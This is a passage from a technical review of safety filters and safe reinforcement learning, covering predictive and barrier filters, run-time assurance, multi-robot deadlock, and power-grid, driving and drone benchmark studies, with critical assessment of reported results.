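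A predictive filter avoids this by examining only the current situation. Before a drone carries out a proposed action, the filter simulates that action followed by a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover. It accepts the action if the simulated flight stays within the limits and ends in a state where the drone can remain safely. The drone then always has a safe plan, because if the next proposed action fails its check, the drone follows the backup manoeuvre from the last accepted simulation.

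Some predictive filters also search for a modified action when the proposed one fails the check. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes such a filter for cars driven close to the limit of grip, where designers often have to trade performance against caution. A filter with a poor backup manoeuvre rejects actions from which a better manoeuvre could have recovered. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods by the set of situations in which each does not intervene.

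Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between work done in advance and work done on board. If engineers can identify a large set of safe end states beforehand, the filter needs only a short simulation. Otherwise it must simulate further ahead, where noise and errors in the model make the prediction less reliable. The software also checks the simulated path only at separate points, so it could in principle miss a violation between them.

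### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a monitor hands control to a verified backup when a limit is near. Hobbs and colleagues also use the term for barrier filters. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for the simplest version, known as Simplex. If the predicted next state is in the safe set, the policy's action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup's action replaces it.

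An abrupt switch like this can chatter. The backup pulls the system away from the edge, the policy regains control and pushes it back toward the edge, and the rapid alternation wears out actuators. A latch can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead. A barrier filter avoids most of the problem because its corrections grow gradually, but it needs derivatives of the system's equations and usually more computation.

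The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, is a latched system of this kind. It compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The mechanism would work the same way if the untrusted controller were a neural network instead of a pilot.

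### Training with the filter switched on

Engineers can add a filter to a policy after training, but a policy trained without it may keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter must override. Using the filter during training lets the policy adapt to it and also prevents violations while the policy learns.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of including projection filters in training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, so the learning algorithm uses only its proposed actions and their results. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy network, and the algorithm computes how changes in the network's weights affect the corrected action. They proved that the best achievable performance is the same for both.

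Learning a good policy is harder because of action aliasing, in which the filter changes different proposals to the same action. On the feeder, proposals of −0.05, 0 and +0.30 all become −0.10 and earn the same reward. The algorithm therefore receives no signal that −0.05 was closest to a safe action, and learning can stall. When the filter is inside the network, the gradient across these proposals is always zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm relies on a learned estimate of each proposal's value, and errors in that estimate can leave enough of a gradient for learning to continue.

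The experiments covered four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy and navigating around obstacles. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment clearly worked better than putting it inside the network on every task except the pendulum. Some runs with the filter inside the network failed to converge. For a class of algorithms with randomised policies, the two arrangements are mathematically identical.

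The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the corrected action. Because the filter enforces the limit, the penalty only has to guide learning. With such remedies, at least one version with the filter inside the network always matched or beat the penalised alternative, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### What a perfect filter costs in performance

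Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not limit how good a policy can become if training continues long enough. Many researchers have assumed otherwise.

In their setting, the probability of ever entering a failure state must be exactly zero, so there is no budget for violations. They take the largest set of states in which some policy can remain forever without failing, and define an action as safe if every state that could follow it lies in that set. A perfect filter turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem has three parts:

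1. Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the system never leaves the safe set.
2. If the algorithm converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards and fixed dynamics, it also converges with the filter in place.
3. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best policy that never fails.

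The third part follows from comparing two maximisations. Write r for the reward, φ(s, a) for the action that the filter sends when the policy proposes a in state s, and V for any estimate of the value of future states. Then

max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]} = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]},

where s′ is the state that follows the action actually carried out. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Each side defines a procedure for improving the estimate V, and repeating that procedure always leads to a single solution. Since the procedures are identical, so are the best achievable rewards.

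The theorem requires every training episode to start in a nonempty safe set. Rewards must be bounded, and the reward function, dynamics and filter must not change over time. The sets and functions involved must also meet some technical conditions. For the convergence result, the algorithm's own conditions, such as trying enough different actions, must also hold in the filtered environment.

These conditions are hard to meet. "Every state that could follow" includes the most unlikely ones, so there may be no safe set if disturbances can be arbitrarily large. If an operator changes a feeder's switching, the feeder's dynamics are not fixed unless the policy and the filter both receive the switch positions as part of the state. The comparison is also only with the best safe policy, so a policy that ignores the limits may still get a higher reward. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes,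 so it is compatible with the stalling that Markgraf and colleagues observed.

A perfect filter is rarely available. Oh and colleagues tested learned approximations on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other, it had to circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. The policy received 72 measurements in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to compute a filter on a grid of possible states.

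The team used RL to train a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, along with a network that estimates the value V. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter overrides the policy when the estimated V is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action if the car nearly stops without a violation. They compared both filters with CPO and with an ordinary RL algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation, using five random seeds per method.

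The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some because its network is only approximate, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Policies trained with the filters earned at least as much reward as the alternatives. On the circling task, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the highest reward, probably because the filter kept the car from wasting time on attempts that would have ended at the wall. CPO learned much more slowly. When trained to convergence, it caught up on the first task but still earned less than the rollout filter on the second.

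The experiment used a simulated car, and the rollout filter made its forecasts with a simulator, so the zero violations do not show how the filter would perform with a wrong model or on a real car. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other, and exclude the 2 million steps used beforehand to train the fallback. Still, on these two fairly simple tasks, a filter less perfect than the one in the theorem prevented violations without lowering the reward.

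### Caution against accuracy

The theorem has little bearing on the cautious filters that engineers often have to use. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that, for complex systems, the safe sets engineers can write down as formulas may be far smaller than the largest possible one. A policy used with such a filter can be optimal only among the actions the filter allows.

An overly cautious filter can also make a system less safe, because people may turn it off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds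 remained before recovery became impossible.

Predictive filters can also intervene late, which avoids much of the excess caution they are criticized for. But a late intervention leaves less room for error in the model, and Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee is void if the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers usually address this by designing for a range of models, as with the sensitivity of 0.07 on the feeder. The guarantee then holds only if the true value lies in the range, and a wider range makes the filter more cautious. Better measurements ease both problems. If engineers can establish that the sensitivity is at least 0.09, the filter needs only −0.111 instead of −0.143.

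### When no safe action exists

Sometimes no available action passes the filter. If one unit of reactive power equals the inverter's full rating and the panels are using 99% of that rating, the inverter can absorb at most √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.141 units. That is enough for the optimistic filter's −0.10 but not for the careful filter's −0.143. The same problem can happen when a gust pushes a drone out of its safe set, or when one bus on a feeder needs more reactive power while its neighbour needs less.

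Good design prevents some cases in which no safe action is available. If the safe set accounts for equipment limits, a system that starts inside it always has a safe action, as long as the model remains valid. A predictive filter can use its stored backup plan. On the feeder, the inverter can reduce its solar output slightly, which lowers the voltage directly and also frees capacity for reactive power.

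For the remaining cases, designers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition by some amount but penalises the violation heavily. The filter then always returns an action, normally with only a small violation. Without extra margin, however, the guarantee is lost when it matters most. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, show that when robots have limited braking, some slack remains however large the penalty is. They prove an upper bound on this slack and enlarge the safety margin to match, so that the robots still keep the distance they need. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also lists a fallback for failed optimisation as a requirement for a filter, along with up-to-date state estimates and corrective actions that the equipment can carry out.

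### Filters for large systems

Shields and reachability grids both grow exponentially with the number of variables, and *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for assisting human racing drivers, says that filters for complex systems are generally hard to compute. One of the two main alternatives is to approximate V with a neural network, which can handle dozens of variables but carries no guarantee, as the violations that occurred with the value-based filter show. The other is to simulate a backup manoeuvre, which is computationally practical even for a large system and can restore the guarantee if the model is accurate and a safe end state exists.

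A car or a multirotor drone can usually stop, and an aeroplane can circle, so a safe end state is easy to find. A power grid cannot stop because it must keep supplying its customers, so its operators have to find backup settings that stay safe as demand and sunshine change.

### Why drones in a swarm can block each other

The obvious approach for a swarm is to give each pair of drones its own barrier function. In a swarm of 100, each drone then runs a filter with up to 99 conditions, although it can usually ignore distant neighbours. A drone may be able to satisfy each condition alone but not all of them at once. For example, if two others are closing in on it from the left and right, the condition for the drone on the right may require it to accelerate left at 1 m/s² or more, and the condition for the drone on the left may require the same acceleration to the right, so it cannot satisfy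 both. A central filter could slow all three drones, but it would need every drone's data in time and would have to solve a much larger problem.

Even when the conditions are compatible, the drones may stop for good. Suppose two drones have to swap places and meet head-on at the minimum distance. Each policy proposes flying forward at 1 metre per second. The filters forbid any further approach, so each one substitutes the closest permitted velocity, which is zero. Flying sideways is also permitted and would let the drones pass each other, but it is further from the proposal, so both drones hover until their batteries run low.

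In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe such a deadlock as an equilibrium of forces, in which the pull towards each robot's goal balances the push from the safety conditions. They prove that deadlocked states exist and lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the robots stall where moving on would break the limit. The complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) extends the theory and identifies starting positions, goals and controller settings that inevitably end in deadlock.

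Collision filters do not detect this failure, because hovering drones break no distance limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same gap in self-driving cars, where existing filters mainly prevent collisions and keep the car on the road but do not check whether it can still complete its route.

Several methods get robots out of a deadlock or keep them from entering one. Grover and colleagues give an algorithm that each robot can run by itself, and prove that the algorithm brings the robots to their goals without collisions. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator of when the robots need to start resolving a deadlock. Rostomyan and colleagues make the robots' filters depend on one another through a matrix that sets how readily each robot yields to each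 of the others. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if this matrix and the robots' ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. In their simulations, the robots also coped when some of them failed, but the team has not reported tests on real robots.

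## Power grid experiments in simulation

Many simulated experiments on transmission grids, the high-voltage networks that carry power between regions, concern overloaded lines. Power divides among parallel routes according to their reactance, so operators cannot choose which line it takes, but they can change the routes.

Suppose 150 MW flows between two cities over two lines that can each carry 90 MW, and the first line has half the reactance of the second. The first line then carries 100 MW, which exceeds its limit, and the second carries 50. Disconnecting the first line wouldn't help, because the second would then carry all 150 MW. Operators can instead change how equipment is connected inside a substation. A large substation usually has at least two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and loads connect, and operators can move equipment from one to another. If such a move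 lengthens the first route and raises its reactance by half, the flows become 86 and 64 MW. Both lines are then within their limits, and the operators haven't had to pay a power station to change its output.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

In 2019 RTE, the French transmission operator, launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) to see whether RL could find such switching actions. From 2020 on, the contests ran on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the contests and their entries.

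Every five simulated minutes, the controller receives the line flows, generation, demand and switch positions. It may then change one substation and one line, and the simulator computes the new flows. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. Equipment that has just been switched cannot be switched again immediately. The run ends as soon as any load or generator is disconnected from the grid.

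| Contest | What was new | How the winner worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, switching only | Two winners: pure RL trained on easier tasks first, and RL that simulated its best candidates |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations, planned maintenance | RL for the substations, a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| Summer 2020 | Attacks on lines in one track, 118 substations in the other | A neural network proposed actions and simulation chose among them |
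| 2021 | Alarms to a human operator | A similar network plus rules for recovery and emergencies |
| 2022 | 40% renewable energy | Tree search with a neural network, plus an optimiser for generator output |
| 2023 | The same contest again | RL for switching, plus an optimiser for generator output |

Grid2Op lets a controller simulate an action before carrying it out, and every solution in the survey used this feature except the 2019 winner, which relied on RL alone. The controller that won both tracks in the summer of 2020 combined a neural network with simulation in the usual way. The network assigned a probability to every switching action. The software then simulated the most probable actions and carried out the one with the lowest risk, judged by how heavily it loaded the lines. When the grid was safe, a rule returned the substations to their original layout.

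It's hard to say how much the learning contributed, because entries with little or no learning did nearly as well. An expert system that simulated 200 switching actions came second on the 118-substation grid in 2020. In 2021, the second-place controller simulated 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and took the one with the lowest peak loading. The runner-up in 2022 combined a brute-force search over 314 actions with a conventional optimiser, and its team had tried RL without getting better results. The third-place controller that year used no learning and tried 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions combined with changes in generator output.

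These results suggest that looking ahead mattered more than the policy. The network mainly narrowed tens of thousands of actions to a few candidates, and a greedy search could also narrow the set. An earlier team had produced the list of 208 actions by running a greedy search over the whole set and keeping the actions it used.

Comparing controllers with the true optimum would be more informative, but nobody can compute that optimum at this scale. Optimal power flow (OPF) is the standard calculation for finding the cheapest generator settings within the grid's limits. Adding every switching option makes it NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. According to van der Sar and colleagues, many existing methods are slow, cover only a few substations, ignore voltage, or optimise a single moment instead of a sequence. The contests therefore rank controllers only against one another,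 and how far the best one is from the optimum is unknown.

### Plain RL, rules and shields

RL2Grid, a benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, shows more clearly what RL achieves by itself. It has 39 tasks on seven Grid2Op grids, 32 on switching and seven on generator output. The easiest switching tasks offer 50 actions, which the team selected by simulation, and the hardest offers 73,357. On some grids, an "opponent" disconnects random lines without warning.

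The score is the survival rate, the share of a month for which the grid stays up. The team also tested two rules based on operators' practice. The first does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The second uses such quiet periods to restore the original layout. The table gives the best average among the algorithms tested, at the easiest level:

| Grid | Switching, plain RL | Switching, RL with a rule | Generator output, plain RL |
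|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 36, with attacks | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 118, maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 118, with attacks and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the larger grids, even the best combination kept the power on for only about eight days of the month. The rules helped even though the versions that used them trained for fewer steps. Each run had a 48-hour computing limit, and checking the rules took up part of that time.

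RL2Grid also includes 64 tasks with separate constraints, of two kinds. One kind records a violation whenever generation falls short of demand or part of the grid splits off, and allows none. The other counts overloaded lines and lines that the simulator has disconnected to protect them, and allows a set total. Marchesini and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on the smallest grid with each kind of constraint. It controlled the grid poorly and still frequently exceeded the limits. Its overloads were even worse than those of the unconstrained algorithms, which the team suggests may be because the constraints made the whole problem harder to optimise. The zero limit probably made things worse, because a run ends at the first violation, so each failed run gives the algorithm only one violation to learn from, at its last step.

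Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by adding a language model in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*. They trained a policy with separate estimates of reward and safety cost. A language model reviewed recorded decisions that had turned out unsafe or poor and suggested better switching actions, which the simulator checked before the algorithm learned from them. On the 36- and 118-bus grids, they report longer survival and lower safety cost than with the same RL algorithm alone or with safety costs added. But the safety cost is calculated from the shares of buses and lines outside their limits. On a grid with 186 lines, one badly overloaded line adds only about half a percentage point to the share for lines, even though it can start a cascade.

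A run-time shield should be a more direct remedy. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combined one with a two-level controller. The upper level is a policy that picks a switching action from a short list. The lower level simulates that action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would exceed its limit, in which case the controller does nothing. Malik trained the policies on the 14-bus grid, then tested them on the same grid with forced line outages and on a larger grid not used in training. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. A peak loading above 1 means an overload.

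| Controller | Outages: steps survived | Outages: peak loading | Outages: vetoes | New grid: steps survived | New grid: peak loading | New grid: vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 50 | 1.21 | 0 | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield without the two-level policy | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level policy, no shield | not reported | not reported | not reported | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
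| Two-level policy and shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In a separate test without outages, safety rules did not make up for choosing actions at random. Random actions with safety rules survived 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for plain RL and 188 for RL with a shield.

Under outages, the full system clearly beat the other two, but it is unclear how much the shield contributed. It intervened only once every four runs, and Malik did not report results for the two-level policy without it. The shield also did not provide the hard guarantee that Malik describes, since ordinary RL with a shield had an average peak loading of 1.14. If an outage has already overloaded a line, vetoing an action and doing nothing does not relieve it.

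On the new grid, all four controllers survived every step, and plain RL kept its lines almost as lightly loaded as the full system did. This contradicts Malik's statement that plain RL also failed there. The preprint also describes the new grid inconsistently, with 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, although the Grid2Op grid with 59 lines has 36 substations. It describes the shield-only controller in two different ways, and it does not explain how a network sized for the small grid's 20 lines can choose among 59. Until someone replicates the result, it is weak evidence for the shield and even weaker evidence for transfer between grids.

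### Voltage control on a model of New England

Contest grids are small and partly invented, so tests on operators' own models carry more weight. Engineers at ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid of the north-eastern United States, worked with academics on *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The controller starts from a grid with voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. and has to bring them all back into that range, preferably in a single round of adjustments.

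The operators' first concern was that their data about the grid might be wrong. Shi and colleagues tested this by training controllers on models with false impedances (an impedance combines a line's resistance and reactance). They used four versions:

1. the correct model;
2. an 8% error on one line;
3. a 20% error on one line;
4. random errors between −20% and +20% on every line.

The team then tested each controller on the correct model. They used two standard test grids, with 14 and 200 buses, and ran 10,000 training and 5,000 test episodes. On the 200-bus grid, the controllers came close to the best possible score whichever model they had trained on, and typically corrected the voltages in one round. When the team added energy losses to the reward, wrong impedances had some effect on the losses but little on voltage control.

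This result is encouraging but less surprising than it sounds. The voltage band is 0.10 p.u. wide, and a controller that aims for the middle and gets a 0.03 p.u. correction wrong by 20% misses its target by only 0.006 p.u. Random errors also partly cancel. The study did not test a database that understated every impedance by 20%, which would be a harder test.

The second concern was the loss of lines. The team used ISO New England's production model, which has about 21,000 buses, 24,000 branches and 19,000 breakers. They merged buses connected only by breakers and reduced the model to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches. They trained a controller on 20 selected contingencies, each with one or two components out, and tested it 5,000 times on ten new ones. According to the paper, the controller cleared the voltage violations in a single round in every test.

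The 5,000 tests average 500 per contingency, with different patterns of demand and generation. The result is therefore better evidence about varied conditions than about varied faults, and this report later discusses what 5,000 clean tests can prove statistically. The team chose the ten contingencies for their variety and difficulty, but the paper does not list them. Some cases may also have been easy. For the earlier test on the 20 training contingencies, the paper mentions a score for cases in which losing the line had itself cured the violation before the controller acted.

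Despite the paper's title, the controller never acted on the New England grid. In the impedance experiment, the "real world" was a simulated test grid with the correct impedances. The contingency experiment used a simplified model of the actual grid, and nothing in the paper indicates that its impedances differed between training and testing. The experiments therefore tested wrong impedances and new contingencies separately, on different grids, whereas an operator would face both at once. Merging buses also removes the breakers from the model, so the tests could not include a stuck breaker or a substation that its breakers have split in two.

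The study did not compare the controller with optimal power flow (OPF) or with operators' existing rules, so it does not show that learning was needed. Its results suggest that a policy can adjust equipment unnecessarily when its reward counts only voltage. On the 200-bus grid, one controller for 17 voltage-adjusting transformers moved 16 or all 17 of them in 98% of tests. After the team added a reward for leaving equipment alone, the controller never moved more than 11. A second controller with the same reward but a different random start still moved 11 or more in 87% of tests.

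### Frequency and overloaded lines in East China

When East China loses a large power import and its grid frequency falls, five provincial systems share the shortfall in preset proportions based on their reserves. Sharing it this way restores the balance but doesn't take into account where the extra power will flow, so it often overloads the lines between provinces. Operators then have to readjust, sometimes several times.

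In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to handle both problems together. It sets the output of each power station, and a Lagrangian constraint limits the expected number of overloaded lines. The team, which included staff of the grid company, used operating data from May to August 2021 for a network of 4,463 buses and 579 generators. They varied demand by up to 10% up or down and simulated failures of two high-voltage direct-current links. This produced 120,000 snapshots, and they kept 20,000 of them for testing. They trained five controllers that differed only in their random seed.

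| Controller | Tests with balance not restored | Tests with lines still overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 68 |
| 4 | 0 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 |

All five controllers restored the balance in every test, but three of them left lines overloaded in some tests. In the worst case, three lines or groups of lines were still over their limits. Zhou and colleagues claim "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints" in their conclusion. Their results contradict this, and their method can't guarantee it because it limits only an expected total. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend training several controllers, comparing them, and checking each decision before carrying it out. The last step amounts to adding a safety filter.

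The existing rule, which shares the shortfall by reserves, did far worse, leaving between one and three overloads in all 20,000 tests. The learned controllers also cut energy losses by about 2 to 3% and needed less than 20 milliseconds per decision. But the rule takes no account of line limits, and in this comparison it stopped after its first round, without the readjustments that operators make in practice. The result shows the value of considering line limits, but because the study did not include an OPF calculation, it doesn't show that RL considers them better than OPF would.

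"Frequency" also has a narrow meaning here, because the controller's inputs and reward contain the shortfall in power but not how the frequency changes over the following seconds. The tests therefore show that the controller can replace the missing power, while faster automatic controls would have to stop the initial fall in frequency. The data came from a working grid, but the controller acted only on stored snapshots, unlike the control-centre system in Jiangsu, one of the provinces in this grid.

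### The price of fewer overloads

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows the trade-off between cost and safety more clearly. In one task, the controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators on a 118-bus grid run and how much they produce. The team compared plain PPO and its Lagrangian version with two simple rules. The merit-order rule switches on the cheapest generators first until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve, ignoring line limits. The other keeps every generator on.

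| Controller | Cost per day | Overload rate | Reserve shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | not stated | not stated |
| Lagrangian PPO | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | not stated | not stated |

Plain PPO was cheapest, but its reward included only cost, so part of the saving presumably came from breaking limits. The Lagrangian version cost more than twice as much and still overloaded lines 6% of the time. When Pan and colleagues cut the line ratings to 85%, the Lagrangian version's overload rate rose to 16%, compared with 49% for plain PPO. With 15% more demand, the rates were 9% and 41%, respectively.

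The Lagrangian method did much better here than on RL2Grid, possibly because an overload in this task does not end the run, which gives the algorithm many more examples to learn from. But a transmission operator could not accept overloads 6% of the time. The cost comparison is also incomplete. Lagrangian PPO cost 21% more than merit order, which ignores line limits, and 19% less than running every generator, a deliberately wasteful baseline. A fairer baseline would be security-constrained unit commitment, the optimisation that market operators use to choose generators within line limits.

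The benchmark's main advance is speed, which comes from running both the power-flow calculations and the training on a graphics processor. For one task with batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a feeder, this cut training from about 17 hours to 79 seconds. Faster simulation lets researchers train with more random seeds and test more conditions, which is important when otherwise identical controllers differ in how often they fail, as in East China.

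### Voltage on distribution feeders

The main constraint on feeders that serve homes is usually the allowed voltage range. Su and colleagues tabulate 17 studies of voltage control with safe RL. Eleven require the limits to hold at every step, mostly through safety layers or projections, and five use softer cumulative limits.

*SAVER* (2021) describes a safety layer based on DistFlow, a standard set of power-flow equations for tree-shaped feeders. Take a line with resistance r and reactance x that delivers real power P and reactive power Q to its far end. If V₀ is the voltage at the near end and V the voltage at the far end, then

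V₀² = V² + 2(rP + xQ) + (r² + x²)(P² + Q²)/V².

The last term comes from the losses in the line, and the layer's model leaves it out. Since voltages are close to 1, the model also replaces V₀² − V² with 2(V₀ − V). What remains is linear:

V = V₀ − (rP + xQ).

The layer uses the same formula, extended to every bus, to calculate how each inverter affects each voltage. It can then correct any proposed action that would take a voltage out of the band.

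The simplification causes small errors that can lead the layer to approve voltages below the lower limit. On the example feeder, with r and x both 0.04 and 1.02 p.u. at the substation, panels that send back one unit of power raise the far-end voltage to 1.060 according to the linear formula. The full equation gives 1.057, so the layer is slightly too cautious at the upper limit. When the houses draw 1.75 units in the evening, the linear formula gives 0.950, which is just acceptable, but the true voltage is 0.943, so the layer would approve a violation. Raising the layer's lower limit by 0.007 would fix this particular case. *SAVER* leaves tightening the limits to account for model errors to future work and assumes that the operator knows every line's resistance and reactance.

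Lagrangian controllers do not need that knowledge. *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (2024) presents one that minimises losses while keeping voltages within the allowed band. A standard Lagrangian penalises violations through an adjustable multiplier. The augmented version adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which typically damps the swings that occur when the multiplier is used alone. In simulations on 33- and 69-bus feeders, the method significantly outperformed other RL approaches. For a 118-bus network, several controllers were trained together and then acted independently.

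The argument for this method is that accurate feeder models are lacking, but in a simulation, the simulator's own model is exact. A researcher could run OPF on it and report how close the learned controller comes to the lowest possible losses, which a comparison with other RL methods doesn't show.

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) concerns converters that even out the load on a feeder's three phases. The limits on each converter's power are easy to enforce without a model of the feeder because they involve only the converters themselves, but the voltages depend on how the whole network responds to all the converters together. The controller therefore has a gate that lets it explore when an action seems safe and otherwise substitutes a safer one. The gate's accuracy is critical because an error could let an unsafe action through.

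### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op computes a steady state every five minutes and nothing in between, so it could not show a cascade as fast as the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal. The simulator also handles voltage control and balances generation and demand itself. A controller can therefore run a Grid2Op grid for a month without facing that kind of failure. The transmission tasks in PowerZooJax simplify the physics further by using the DC approximation, which leaves out reactive power and voltage differences.

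The contests test N-1 security only partially, because at most they add an opponent that disconnects some lines. Marchesini and colleagues recommend checking every possible loss of a line or generator, or training an opponent to find the worst ones. Checking every loss takes considerable computation, since their 118-substation grid has 186 lines and 62 generators. Doing so at every step of a month would require about two million power-flow calculations per run.

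They list many other gaps between their benchmark and operators' practice. Real grids can have thousands of buses. The benchmark's demand and weather data are realistic but synthetic. The simulator disconnects a line after a sustained overload, whereas operators try never to let one overheat. In a real substation, some equipment cannot connect to every busbar. Some maintenance requires people on site, which restricts what operators can switch. Experts also disagree about how often switches can operate without wearing out, and a learned controller may use them far more than a person would.

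Look-ahead is more reliable in these simulations than it would be on a real grid. When a contest controller or Malik's shield simulates an action in Grid2Op, the forecast uses the same grid equations that then determine the outcome. An operator's forecast relies on a database with wrong impedances, missing solar panels and switches recorded in the wrong position. The impedance experiment by Shi and colleagues is a rare test of such errors, but its policy acts without a look-ahead, so the experiment doesn't show how the errors would affect one.

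## Driving and drone experiments in simulation

Researchers usually compare safe-RL algorithms on small simulated robots before trying them on anything like a grid or a road. OpenAI released the best-known set of such tests, Safety Gym, in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it with more robots and tasks and ran 16 algorithms on 54 of its environments.

The "car" in these tests is a small robot with two driven wheels and a free rear wheel. In the goal task it drives to a marked spot, which moves once the car arrives. In the push task it pushes a box to a target, and in the circle task its reward rises the faster it circles and the closer it stays to the edge of a disc. Depending on the task, it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar, knocks a vase or crosses a boundary, but not for a near miss. The simulations have no lanes, traffic rules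 or human drivers, so the tests show how well an algorithm handles constraints but provide little evidence about driving.

### Average cost and clean episodes

Researchers can summarise such a test by the average cost per episode or by the share of episodes without a violation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report both in *SB-TRPO*. They set every cost budget to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, with the average reward in brackets. It includes constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, which are both standard RL algorithms. The "point" is a simpler robot than the car, and the hopper and swimmer are jointed robots that must obey a speed limit.

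| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 86% (8.7) | 81% (13) | 99% (0.96) | 99% (7.5) |
| Car, push | 65% (−0.20) | 89% (−0.21) | 93% (−1.4) | 71% (0.53) |
| Car, goal | 45% (2.6) | 75% (0.29) | 82% (−0.89) | 66% (2.1) |
| Point, push | 59% (−0.47) | 78% (−0.65) | 77% (−1.6) | 79% (0.43) |
| Point, goal | 47% (2.8) | 79% (0.11) | 86% (−1.5) | 68% (2.4) |
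| Hopper, speed limit | 58% (890) | 60% (160) | 100% (880) | 100% (860) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 57% (40) | 33% (21) | 99% (−3.8) | 98% (49) |

The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. On the car's circle task, PPO-Lagrangian has the higher average cost, 22 against 18 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but also the higher share of clean episodes. It breaks the limit less often and does worse when it does, with an average cost of about 157 per violating episode against about 95. If any violation wrecks the robot, the share of clean episodes is the number to look at. If each violating step adds a little wear, average cost is better. (The differences between seeds are large here, so the example illustrates the measures better than it ranks the algorithms.)

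CPO has the most clean episodes on several tasks, but it gets them by keeping the robot out of the part of the arena where the hazards and the goal are. Wagner and colleagues saw this avoidance in the videos. CPO's rewards are also negative on both push tasks and both goal tasks, which means that the robot mostly fails to make progress.

They trace this to CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward whenever no nearby policy meets the budget. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only through a junction with a safe exit and a dangerous one. It can lower its expected cost by learning to take the safe exit or by staying away from the junction. They prove that in a small example of this kind, CPO never again raises its probability of entering the junction, even after it has learned which exit is safe.

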